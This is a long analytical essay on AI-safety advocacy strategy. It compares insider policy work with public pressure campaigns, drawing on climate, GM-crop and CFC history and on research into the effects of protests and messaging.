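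The same separation limits what these groups can do about catastrophic risk. A law against abusive images doesn't make it harder to build a biological weapon, and an artists' union has little reason to use its influence to push for testing whether models can help build one. Leicht hopes such groups will provide political support from one policy fight to the next. They have a clear reason to do so when a proposal threatens all of them, as the moratorium on state laws did, but less reason to agree on what a new law should contain.

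Leicht would leave much of that work to experts. He proposes transparency and reporting rules first, then independent assessment, and finally targeted laws to fix whatever problems the assessors find. But *contra leicht on ai pauses* asks what happens if the assessors find that only a global pause would be safe enough. Leicht doesn't specify a response because he thinks it is too early to know which laws the last stage will need.

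By April 2026, Leicht had divided AI policy by how much precision it needs. He thinks public attention may be necessary for large changes, such as redistributing wealth after job losses, and is good at stopping bad proposals. But he would keep rules for the most advanced models out of public debate for as long as possible, because the success of those rules depends on details and because voters' views of AI will follow their views of the economy and of politicians they already dislike. He suggests that groups on both sides use political spending to encourage candidates to talk about other issues.

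Leicht admits that the democratic objection to his plan "keeps me up". He answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem before voters judge the result. That reasonably describes representative government, but it is less convincing when lobbyists have paid to keep the problem out of the campaign. His plan also relies on the pressure from voters that it tries to avoid. He tells companies to compromise now because angry voters will otherwise impose something worse, but companies will believe him only if they expect somebody to organise those voters.

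### Leicht's forecasts and the events of 2026

The 2026 midterm elections were not quiet on AI, although Leicht had told ChinaTalk in August that he wouldn't be surprised if they were "still fairly quiet". *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though more named corruption and the cost of living. Leicht also doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue. The poll doesn't show whether he was right, because its question covered AI and data centres together.

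Some evidence counts against Leicht's claim that public attention makes AI politics volatile. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries that exposed people to competing political messages about AI's economic effects. The messages changed which policies people preferred, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. These results suggest that the public is calmer than Leicht fears, but also harder to mobilise than PauseAI hopes.

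Quiet politics produced a large change in Washington during 2026. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, took AI much more seriously after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well it could find weaknesses in software. Leicht attributes this to worried banks contacting the Treasury, and no popular movement was involved. But he says the resulting policy is too specific to cyberattacks. Giving defenders early access to a model lets them repair software before attackers can use the model, whereas nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen a future model might design. He blames chance and a government with too little expertise, so policy can evidently be erratic even without public pressure.

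Insider advocacy then gained unusually strong support. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and nearly 1,400 employees had by then signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies would still have to agree on a standard and a way to check compliance, and that government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation and bind any company that refused. President Trump had shown no interest, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

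Leicht expects that to change in 2027, once legislators have studied how much voters cared about AI and decided they can't face another election without doing something. In that forecast, public concern gets Congress to act, and experts matter because they have proposals ready. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, which would leave less than two years to settle the precise rules quietly.

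## The case that climate is a poor guide to AI

PauseAI and Leicht draw opposite lessons from climate politics. Others doubt that either lesson applies to AI, because AI differs from climate change in ways that matter to a campaign. Some differences only make a lesson stronger or weaker. For example, campaigners who face a richer industry need more supporters. Other differences make a lesson wrong, because the tactic depended on something that AI lacks.

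| How AI differs from climate | Effect on public pressure | Effect on the climate lesson |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers, billions of emitters | Helps while developers stay few | Changes it |
| Large promised benefits | Hurts a pause more than testing rules | Changes its size |
| Years to act instead of decades | Hurts slow movement-building, may add urgency | Changes it |
| Weaker expert consensus | Hurts | Changes its size |
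| Sharper rivalry between states | Hurts, especially a pause in one country | Changes it for a pause |
| Present harms unlike the feared ones | Helps turnout, may misdirect it | Changes it |
| Some companies back regulation | Helps modest rules more than a pause | Changes it |

### What the differences do to a campaign

Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Even the oil majors, such as ExxonMobil and BP, account for only about 10% of their sector's emissions, according to Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. AI campaigners therefore have far fewer targets. A law requiring AI testing also wouldn't make anyone's commute more expensive, so it avoids one of the main reasons voters turn against climate policy. The advantage of having few targets may not last. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI,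 a British research group, who warn that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. AI developers are also few only in comparison with carbon emitters. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which compares AI with nuclear weapons, calls AI development diffuse because it spans tens of firms and countries.

AI's promised benefits make restraint harder to sell. But climate campaigners were also asking people to give up something useful, since fossil fuels supplied about 84% of the world's energy when Harrison wrote. In one respect they were asking for more, because a fuel tax raises the price of something people already buy, whereas a pause on new AI models would leave the existing ones in use. Some people may not miss the improvements. Several marchers at the London protest in February 2026 told Transformer that people mostly use AI for frivolous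 things, such as making memes, though marchers are not typical voters.

AI campaigners may also have much less time. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an energy-policy researcher's article in *Resources*, calls AI "like climate change on steroids", because the greatest climate risks lie decades ahead while some AI experts expect catastrophe within several years. If so, campaigners can't copy a movement that took three decades to produce mass protests. But the short timeline may also help them, since people may care more about a danger to themselves than about one to their grandchildren.

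Climate scientists had time to build a consensus that reassured policymakers. They also had thermometers, satellites and ice cores, which give climate change what The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, calls "legibility". No instrument measures how close an AI system is to escaping human control. Dahlgren thinks the most striking difference between the two problems is how poorly people understand AI's effects. Companies can therefore find credible experts who disagree with campaigners.

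Governments, however, began climate diplomacy well before scientists broadly agreed about climate change. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* traces it to a 1972 conference in Stockholm. The economist Martin Weitzman, whom Resources cites, argued that even an uncertain chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy. But the early climate meetings mostly led to further talks, and a binding pause on AI would need much firmer agreement.

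Rivalry between states is a more serious obstacle. It is costly for a country to cut emissions alone, but slowing AI alone could also give a rival a military or economic lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them contrasts the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. If AI follows that pattern, public pressure in one country won't secure a treaty until its rival also sees an advantage in restraint.

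Harrison's estimates fit this. He thinks the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, whose petitions gathered several million American signatures, made President Reagan's turn towards arms control 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, but the treaties that followed only 5 to 15 points more likely. Rivals can change their minds, though. Many climate advocates saw China as obstructing climate action after the Copenhagen summit collapsed, and *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. But China profits from selling solar panels, and it is harder to see how it would profit from slowing AI.

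A heatwave is a mild example of what climate scientists fear, so cutting emissions addresses both the present harm and the future one. AI's present harms are less closely related to the catastrophic ones. In an Anthropic survey cited in *Notes from the other existential risk*, job loss was the most common worry, at 64%, and AI acting against human wishes came last, at 27%. Wage insurance would help a laid-off accountant but do nothing to contain a dangerous model. People do act on harms they can see. *Resources* reports that local opposition had halted or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment. But someone who joins an AI group because of a noisy data centre may leave once the company builds it elsewhere, whereas someone who joins a climate group because of the heat will probably still support its main goal years later.

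Fossil-fuel companies mostly fought climate policy, whereas several AI companies have asked for federal rules, and Anthropic has funded a group that supports candidates who favour them. AI campaigners therefore have allies that climate campaigners rarely had, at least for rules those companies can accept. That support may not extend to a ban on advanced AI. Jehn (2026), in a review of research on the treaty that saved the ozone layer, notes that chemical companies could give up the gases that damaged it because they sold many other products. Oil companies have almost nothing else to sell. Google would survive a ban on advanced AI because it has other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic might not.

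### Genetically modified crops

Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, looked for closer comparisons. He was responding to *The Coming Wave*, in which the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman argues that technologies as widely useful as electricity always spread. Harrison thinks electricity is the wrong comparison for restraining AI, because individual inventors developed it without billion-dollar companies or an arms race behind them. He chose his cases by asking who was developing a technology, what they stood to gain, and why other people wanted to stop it. He researched most cases for two to four hours each, but spent 70 to 80 hours on European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops. He also surveyed six historians.

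In the mid-1980s most Europeans knew little about genetic modification. GM crops reached Europe in March 1996, the same month as the mad cow disease crisis, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither had anything to do with GM food, but press coverage turned hostile and campaigners stepped up their protests. They attacked companies by name ("Monsatan" for Monsanto) and talked more about injustice than about risk. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and by 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new crops.

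Harrison estimates that protests made this outcome 30 to 50 percentage points more likely, but such figures are informed guesses. A reader commented on *Efficacy of AI Activism* that his original numbers overestimated the influence of protests by an unknown amount, and Harrison edited the article in response.

Harrison concludes that protests could help bring about an American pause on AI, but that this would be hard to achieve in the next few years. The GM case suggests that small protests can be enough, and that an event needn't be a catastrophe to change public opinion. But the anti-GM campaigners also had support in government, including from Green parties, and Harrison found no comparable support for an AI pause in 2023. Sanders and Casar have since proposed one, but they are legislators and don't control the government.

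GM crops were also easier to stop than AI because shoppers gained little from them and each European government could refuse them without waiting for a treaty. The biotech industry spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Harrison also thought in 2023 that AI companies lobbied no more than it had. That reason for optimism has been much weaker since Leading the Future launched.

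The GM case is also a warning that public pressure can produce bad rules. The protesters defeated a powerful industry but probably left Europe with a worse policy. Most scientists consider the crops safe, and Harrison agrees that Europe regulated them too heavily.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

One of Harrison's critics would prefer policymakers to treat AI as they treated chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFCs, and they have since phased out almost all of them. The critic thinks public mobilisation helps only when it grows out of scientific consensus and directs officials to the scientists. Otherwise officials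 may hear that voters dislike AI and restrict useful systems while leaving the dangerous ones alone.

In the United States, however, some action came before experts agreed. In November 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban CFC sprays. Oregon passed its own ban in June 1975, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. That month the manufacturer SC Johnson removed CFCs from its production lines, although an industry executive had urged it to wait for a longer study. In July, the CPSC voted three to two to reject the petition, on the advice of a government task force.

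The National Academy of Sciences backed Molina and Rowland's theory in September 1976 but recommended postponing regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway. The Consumer Product Safety Commission later granted the petition it had rejected, and the federal phase-out began in October 1978. By then many manufacturers had switched to other propellants. CFC releases from sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

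That fall doesn't show how much campaigners achieved, because shoppers and manufacturers both had reasons to switch. SC Johnson credits its chief executive's reading of the evidence and doesn't mention protests. But the order of events suggests that campaigners needn't wait for full scientific agreement, even if federal regulators want most of it before they act.

Accounts of the international treaty differ more sharply. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* plays down the role of public opinion, citing an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 that ranked ozone loss fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. It gives most of the credit to substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified a leading substitute by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But the poll was taken about a decade after the spray-can ban and several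 months after governments signed the treaty, so it can't show that public concern was unimportant at the start.

Jehn gives citizens a larger role. Worried voters pushed countries such as Norway, Canada and the United States to regulate before a global agreement existed. Then, in 1985, scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer far larger than they had expected. This was a *focusing event*, which suddenly draws attention to a problem and may create a chance to pass new laws. The treaty followed two years later. People could easily picture a hole in a shield, and they could protect themselves by staying out of the sun. The greenhouse effect takes much longer to explain. Films have given people familiar images of AI, but these may make the danger seem like fiction.

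Self-interest also helped solve the ozone problem. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, Adil Najam explains that the leading producers expected to switch to substitutes faster than new competitors in countries such as Mexico, India and China. AI companies that ask for regulation may have a similar motive, but they have no obvious substitute to sell in place of frontier models. The United States also stood to gain even if it acted alone. Harrison puts the American benefits at roughly $3.5 trillion, against costs of $21 billion.

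The Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a strong reason to join. Jehn argues that climate negotiators can't easily copy this because almost everything people trade involves fossil carbon. AI negotiators might find it easier because advanced chips are a much narrower class of goods. Hatz describes a proposal to withhold such inputs from countries that refuse to take part.

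### Learning from one case

The CFC phase-out has so many plausible causes that writers can find support in it for very different policies. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) attributes the American decisions on both ozone and climate to their perceived costs and benefits. Daniel Magraw replied that the comparison downplayed important differences between the two problems. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann titled another reply *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012). Nobody can rerun the 1980s without DuPont's substitutes or without the ozone hole, so we can't tell from history alone which mattered more.

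Lessons from the climate movement have the same weakness. Jeffrey Heninger, who studied how American environmentalism became partisan, warns that it can be risky to learn too much from a single case. He thinks broader research supports much of his advice, but the details come from one movement. *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* is harsher. It says Heninger's report has "critical flaws" and should have been rejected if it had been submitted to an academic conference.

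More cases help only if researchers choose them well. Harrison looked for technologies that protesters might have helped to restrain. His list can show that protest sometimes works, but to learn how often it works, he would also have to count the movements that failed.

Comparisons are most informative when the cases are alike in most other ways. Orszag and Dinan (2008) recall in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States led on ozone and resisted action on climate, while Britain did roughly the reverse. A general American dislike of environmental treaties can't explain that pattern, so the reason is probably that the two problems differed in how they affected each country. A similar test for AI would compare American states that had equally worried voters and equally strong technology industries, but only some of which had organised campaigns.

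Hatz argues that comparisons between dissimilar cases can still be useful, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI teaches us something about AI. Climate evidence can also be useful if researchers consider each step from public awareness to policy separately. Whether a protest changes a bystander's mind probably depends little on how many companies cause the problem, so climate research on protests may apply to AI. Research on whether worried voters will accept higher fuel prices is less relevant to AI testing.

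## Whether campaigns and protests change public opinion

Many climate campaigns have assumed that people who learn about the danger will demand action. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption using cinema listings, polls, election results and randomised experiments. They have found good evidence that campaigns can get people's attention, but much less evidence that the attention lasts.

### An Inconvenient Truth

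In 2006 the former US vice president Al Gore starred in *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about the evidence for climate change and its likely consequences. It opened across the United States on 2 June, played in more than a thousand cinemas and won an Academy Award. Between June and July, the share of Americans who thought human activity was warming the Earth rose from 41% to 50%, according to Pew polls cited in *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011).

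Few Americans had seen the film by then, so it may have had little to do with that rise. Its audience was also unusual, because people who choose to watch a film about climate change already care about the subject, according to a Time article that Jacobsen quotes.

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, surveyed cinemagoers and students. Watching the film left them better informed, more concerned and more willing to cut their emissions. But a follow-up survey a month later found little change in behaviour, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on*.

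Jacobsen measured the film's effect using purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rather than survey answers. These offsets are payments of about $100 that fund projects such as wind farms or tree planting to make up for the buyer's emissions. The nonprofit Carbonfund gave him records of 12,902 purchases from March 2006 to March 2008, and the distributor listed the 1,389 postal areas where the film had played. He compared areas within ten miles of a showing with areas farther away. People near the cinemas always bought more offsets, so he checked whether the gap widened while the film was playing. This difference-in-differences method assumes that purchases in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the film. Purchases in the two groups did follow similar trends before the film opened and again several months later.

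In June and July 2006, carbon offset purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere. Jacobsen's main estimates range from 45% to 63%, depending on the statistical model. By October the effect had almost disappeared. The offsets typically covered one year, but he found no second rise in the summer of 2007, when committed buyers would have renewed. Carbonfund didn't send a specific reminder when an offset expired, so some buyers may have forgotten.

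The 50% rise was also small in absolute terms, because very few people bought offsets. It amounted to about 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund. If every other seller gained equally, the film offset roughly a year's emissions from 5,500 American households, in a country with more than 100 million. Jacobsen thinks the film could have mattered more by changing how people travelled or which laws they supported, but he had no way to measure that. The film's effect was no smaller in conservative areas than in liberal ones, and may have been larger, which should encourage campaigners.

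### Gore's "We" campaign

Gore's next campaign was much bigger. In spring 2008 his nonprofit, the Alliance for Climate Protection, launched "We", a three-year campaign with a planned budget of $300 million. Gore believed politicians would stay timid until the public demanded action. The Alliance's chief executive, Cathy Zoi, hoped to start a movement that would change public opinion and make leaders treat climate as a top priority, according to Fox News' *Gore announces 3-year 'we' campaign to combat global warming*.

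The Alliance's research suggested that only about 18% of Americans opposed climate action on ideological grounds, according to Grist's *Urgency and solvability*. Roughly a tenth were already active and 35% were taking small steps. Zoi called the rest "fearful and confused", because they knew climate change was a huge problem but didn't understand its causes or what to do about it. The campaign therefore aimed to convince people that the problem was both urgent and solvable. Time noted that instead of polar bears, its advertisements showed Americans building a wind turbine. Other advertisements were to pair political opponents, such as Nancy Pelosi and Newt Gingrich.

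The Alliance wanted 70% of the public to accept that climate change was urgent and solvable, and to make it one of their top three voting issues. It also wanted to recruit 10 million volunteers. These targets covered concern, salience and mobilisation, which are most of the steps between awareness and law.

John Murry, a marketing professor, said the budget should be ten times as high, since Coca-Cola and Pepsi each spent over a billion dollars a year promoting soft drinks (*Gore Group Plans Ad Blitz on Global Warming*, The New York Times, 2008). The Alliance and its political arm ended up spending only $115 million in 2008 and 2009, according to *Climate Shift* (Nisbet, 2011). *A leading expert withdraws his name from Climate Shift report* (Grist, 2011) reports that the sociologist Robert Brulle disputed Nisbet's wider comparison of spending by environmental groups and their opponents. The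 Alliance figure is probably more reliable, because it comes from tax records and from the Alliance itself.

Public concern about global warming fell while the campaign was running. According to Gallup's *Americans' Global Warming Concerns Continue to Drop* (2010), 48% of Americans in March 2010 thought news reports generally exaggerated the seriousness of global warming, up from 41% a year earlier and 31% in 1997. The share who expected it to threaten them or their way of life fell from 40% in 2008 to 32% in 2010. Gallup's *In U.S., Concerns About Global Warming Stable at Lower Levels* (2011) shows that the share who worried about it a great deal or a fair amount fell from 66% in 2008 to 51% in 2011.

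The campaign missed its targets, but it may still have had some effect. Unemployment rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, and people who fear for their jobs may worry less about the climate. In late 2009, someone released emails taken from a British climate research centre, and critics alleged that scientists had manipulated data. Gallup mentions those allegations, an unusually cold winter and growing partisanship as possible reasons for the decline in concern. Jacobsen could compare places near a cinema with places far from one, but the "We" advertisements ran on national television, so nobody knows how far concern would have fallen without them.

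### Politicians, the economy and public concern

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to work out which causes mattered most. They combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a single quarterly index of concern. Pollsters word their questions differently, so the researchers tracked how answers to each repeated question changed over time.

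They then compared the index with five possible causes: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy by groups on both sides, and elite cues. An *elite cue* is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure to followers about what to think on an issue. They measured elite cues using sources such as statements and votes in Congress. According to Scientific American, their measures of advocacy included how often The New York Times mentioned Gore's film. They also accounted for the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

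Cues from political elites and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made statements in favour of climate action, and fell when more Republicans voted against environmental bills. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, from The Journalist's Resource, quotes the researchers' view that the effect of this partisan divide "dwarfed" attempts to inform the public. Media coverage mattered too, but it largely depended on what politicians said and on the economy. Scientific information and extreme weather had almost no effect, although later modelling of a longer period did find that extreme weather had an influence.

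In *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins (2012) write that most advocacy made little difference to public concern. The main exception was *An Inconvenient Truth*, which raised concern strongly but briefly. They conclude that education alone is unlikely to produce lasting support for action, and that campaigners need to combine communication with political organising. PauseAI could cite that as a reason to build a movement. People who prefer to lobby policymakers directly could reply that if voters take their views from politicians, it makes sense to persuade the politicians first.

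The ranking of causes is uncertain. The data cover only nine years, or 36 quarters, and the recession and stronger Republican opposition arrived at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since Democrats have more reason to talk about the climate when voters are already worried. The researchers disclose in a note that when they added the previous quarter's level of concern to the model, none of the causes remained statistically significant. They give technical reasons for leaving it out, but the ranking is weaker evidence because it depends on that choice.

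### Fifty studies of climate activism

Unlike advertising, protest shows that the participants care enough to give up an afternoon or risk arrest. *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 studies by four Yale researchers, sorts findings on what climate activism achieves by the strength of the evidence. The examples below come from Commons Library's summary of the review, which has the same title.

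| Strength of evidence | What activism may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Public opinion and media coverage | Concern in Germany rose by about 1.2 percentage points after protests |
| Moderate | Politicians' statements, votes and the value of high-carbon companies | The Green vote rose by 2 to 2.5 points in German areas exposed to school strikes |
| Suggestive | Policy and emissions | Areas with more environmental activism in the 1970s had less air pollution decades later |

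"Strong" describes the reviewers' confidence that an effect exists, but the effect may be small. A rise of 1.2 points would barely change a politician's calculations. The evidence is also weaker for outcomes closer to the campaigners' goal of lower emissions.

Some of the largest effects are on attention. The school strikes of 2019 led to huge increases in online searches about the climate crisis in 46 countries, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026). The fund gives money to protest groups, so it has an interest in finding that protests work. It also cites a study in which American states with more climate protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after accounting for residents' ideology. The number of environmental lobbying organisations made no significant difference. But a state with little heavy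 industry might have both lower emissions and more people willing to protest against those that remain, so these results may not mean that protest works better than lobbying.

The Commons Library summary also reports that about a quarter of the projects targeted by environmental protesters were delayed or cancelled. Many pipelines and power stations run late without any protests, so this figure means little without a comparison with similar projects that nobody opposed.

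Most of the studies come from Western democracies, particularly Germany, Britain and the United States. Very few followed people long enough to learn whether the effects lasted.

### Separating a protest from the mood that produced it

Organisers tend to protest when and where people are already worried. If residents of a German city are more concerned than other Germans after a march, the march may have happened there because they were already more concerned. A researcher therefore has to estimate what people would have thought without the march.

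Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, compared people in Germany who were surveyed shortly before a climate protest with people surveyed shortly after. The interview schedule had nothing to do with protests, so which group someone fell into was largely a matter of chance. Across 24,535 observations, concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the 14 days after a protest, according to Hertie School's *Climate protests increase concern about climate change in Germany*. Concern rose most where it had been low, and Brehm and Gruhl found no group that became significantly less concerned. They also found no significant difference between the effects of peaceful marches by Fridays for Future, the school strike movement that Greta Thunberg inspired, and civil disobedience by groups such as Extinction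 Rebellion.

This design can give a wrong estimate of a march's effect, because newspapers report on a large march before it happens and a UN summit might prompt both the march and the concern. Other analyses of German surveys haven't always found an effect, and in some data concern began to rise a day or two before the protest. That early rise was part of the march's effect if it happened because people had heard about the march, but if other news caused it, the march may not have raised concern at all.

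Researchers at Germany's ifo Institute and elsewhere used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each area had taken part in school strikes, and compared this with changes in the Green Party's vote. The party gained more where participation was higher. About 7% of its gains between 2019 and 2021 could be traced to the strikes, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections*. Many of the strikers were too young to vote, and the researchers think some of them influenced their parents. In the 2021 federal election, the Greens rose from 8.9% to 14.8%, and 7% of that increase would be about 0.4 percentage points. That could decide a few close seats, but most of the increase had other causes.

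Comparing areas can mislead, because towns with more strikers may have been moving toward green politics anyway. Some protest researchers therefore compare places where it happened to rain on the day of a protest with places where it didn't, since rain keeps people at home whatever their politics.

All these methods work best over short periods. People interviewed before a march are still a good comparison two weeks after it, but within a year both groups have lived through the same elections, heatwaves and further protests, so the march's effect is harder to isolate. Effects on laws are even harder to study, because a country might pass one major climate law in a decade, while a survey can collect thousands of answers in a month. Researchers therefore know most about the stages before a change in law, and have to assume that a small rise in concern eventually influences policy.

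Ordinary polls are too imprecise to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Brehm and Gruhl found. Gallup's 2010 survey questioned 1,014 people and had a margin of error of four percentage points, more than three times that effect. A poll result could also rise by three points after a protest through chance alone.

### Disruptive protest and the radical flank

Support for the climate movement in Germany fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades*. During that time, activists began blocking roads, and a growing share of Germans thought that protests often went too far. This does not necessarily contradict Brehm and Gruhl, because the two surveys asked about different things. A driver stuck behind a blockade can dislike the activists and still worry more about the climate afterwards.

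In a University of Queensland study, extreme protests risked turning people against the activists but could increase concern about climate change, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The researchers call this the "climate activist's dilemma".

The best way to rule out an existing public mood as the cause of a change in opinion is to choose at random who learns about a protest. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British trial of this kind. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest in the two years to October 2025. Most were about Just Stop Oil, a group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects. The researchers picked 100 articles at random, giving widely read ones a better chance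 of selection, and compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

The share who named the environment as one of Britain's top problems rose by 13 points from 13% (Vandeweerdt describes the increase as "13%", presumably meaning percentage points). Support for three environmental policies, including an end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, rose by three points from 47%. But the share who considered themselves environmentalists fell by five points from 54%. The articles had no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on what people intended to do about it.

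Salience therefore rose but concern did not, at least for a few minutes. This makes sense when most people are already worried, because an article can remind them of the problem without telling them anything new. The fall in environmentalist identity may matter more in the long run, since people who see themselves as environmentalists are more likely to act. Vandeweerdt asked twelve colleagues which effect was more important. Six chose policy support, one chose identity, and five thought it was too uncertain to say.

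The trial can't show how long the effects last or what happens when someone reads fifty such articles instead of one. It also left out television and social media, where many people see these protests. Vandeweerdt adds that British opinion became less favourable to environmental action over the same period. If the protests helped, other events outweighed their effect.

A confrontational group might also help its cause by making moderate groups look more reasonable. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Researchers surveyed the same members of the British public before and after the protest. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with, and give more support to, Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group. Climate Emergency Fund and Commons Library cite this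 study as evidence for this "radical flank effect".

The evidence that hearing about Just Stop Oil increased support for Friends of the Earth is suggestive, because someone who started following climate news that week might have heard more about the first group and grown fonder of the second without one causing the other. Two of the researchers, Markus Ostarek and Cathy Rogers, work at Social Change Lab and also wrote its report on the AI safety movement. Their sympathy for protest is a good reason for others to repeat the study, though it doesn't invalidate the result.

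Estimates of a protest group's effect on policy are rare, but there is one for Insulate Britain, which blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The media and members of Parliament mentioned home insulation much more often after the protests. According to Commons Library, researchers estimated a 10% chance that the group brought forward a government insulation scheme by about a year, which is an expected gain of just over a month. That might still justify the time members gave up and the prison terms some of them served, since the group was small and insulation saves energy in every house where it is installed.

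### What messages about AI do to people

There is much less research on AI campaigns than on climate campaigns, and most of it consists of message experiments. Researchers typically assign people at random to see different headlines or arguments, then ask what they think.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that headlines about catastrophic risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and false information. Their three experiments, with 10,800 participants, tested some critics' belief that talk of extinction distracts the public from those immediate harms. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. Whichever they read, they worried much more about the immediate harms than about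 catastrophe.

So the fear of distraction looks mistaken, at least for people who have just read a headline. It is less clear whether talk of extinction persuades anyone to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which argues that campaigners should talk about more immediate harms, describes a test of several messages on about a thousand people. Messages about jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a headline about extinction can make people somewhat more worried and still be a poor way to recruit them.

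Social Change Lab's finding about AI-enabled warfare may help a campaign reach a wide audience, but a ranking of worries doesn't show which ones would lead people to attend a meeting. Vandeweerdt's trial changed what people thought was important but not what they intended to do. The experiments on AI's economic effects that made people less willing to take political action are more concerning, because a campaign about jobs could persuade people yet make them less likely to take part.

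Message experiments also leave out most of the difficulties of campaigning. Researchers pay participants to read the text, nobody argues with it, and participants answer questions a minute later. Outside the laboratory, many people will never see the message, and an AI company can run its own advertisements the next day. Campaigners can use the experiments to choose between two slogans, but not to predict how much a slogan will change public opinion by the next election.

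### A bestselling book and small protests

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably the closest thing AI campaigners have to *An Inconvenient Truth*. In the book, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore agree to stop its development. The book became a New York Times bestseller, so it reached far more people than the institute's technical papers had.

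Nobody has measured the book's effect on public opinion. Sales figures can't show it, because people who buy a book with that title may already be worried. A study like Jacobsen's would also be difficult, because people across the country could order the book online the day it came out, leaving no area without access to serve as a comparison. Researchers could still survey a group of volunteers, give copies to a random half, and survey everyone again several months later.

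Even a good survey might miss the book's main effect, because a national poll gives a legislator who reads the book and then sponsors a bill no more weight than anyone else. If Brulle and his colleagues are right about elite cues, the book could influence the public mainly through a few prominent readers. It would then serve the inside game of persuading policymakers as much as the outside game of building public pressure.

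Nobody has measured the effect of AI protests on opinion either. The London marches of 2026 drew about 1,000 people at most, and the list of partners behind October's American walkout doesn't show how many people left work. In Germany, researchers needed protests on the scale of the school strikes to find effects of a point or two. A few marches in London and San Francisco provide too few places and dates for the same methods to work.

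Small protests can still reach a large audience through the news. Vandeweerdt's method would work well for studying AI protests because it requires articles rather than large crowds. For the price of a survey, researchers could select press coverage of AI protests at random and compare readers with non-readers. They could also ask whether readers think the protesters are mainly concerned about extinction, jobs or data centres, a question there was little reason to include in the climate trial.

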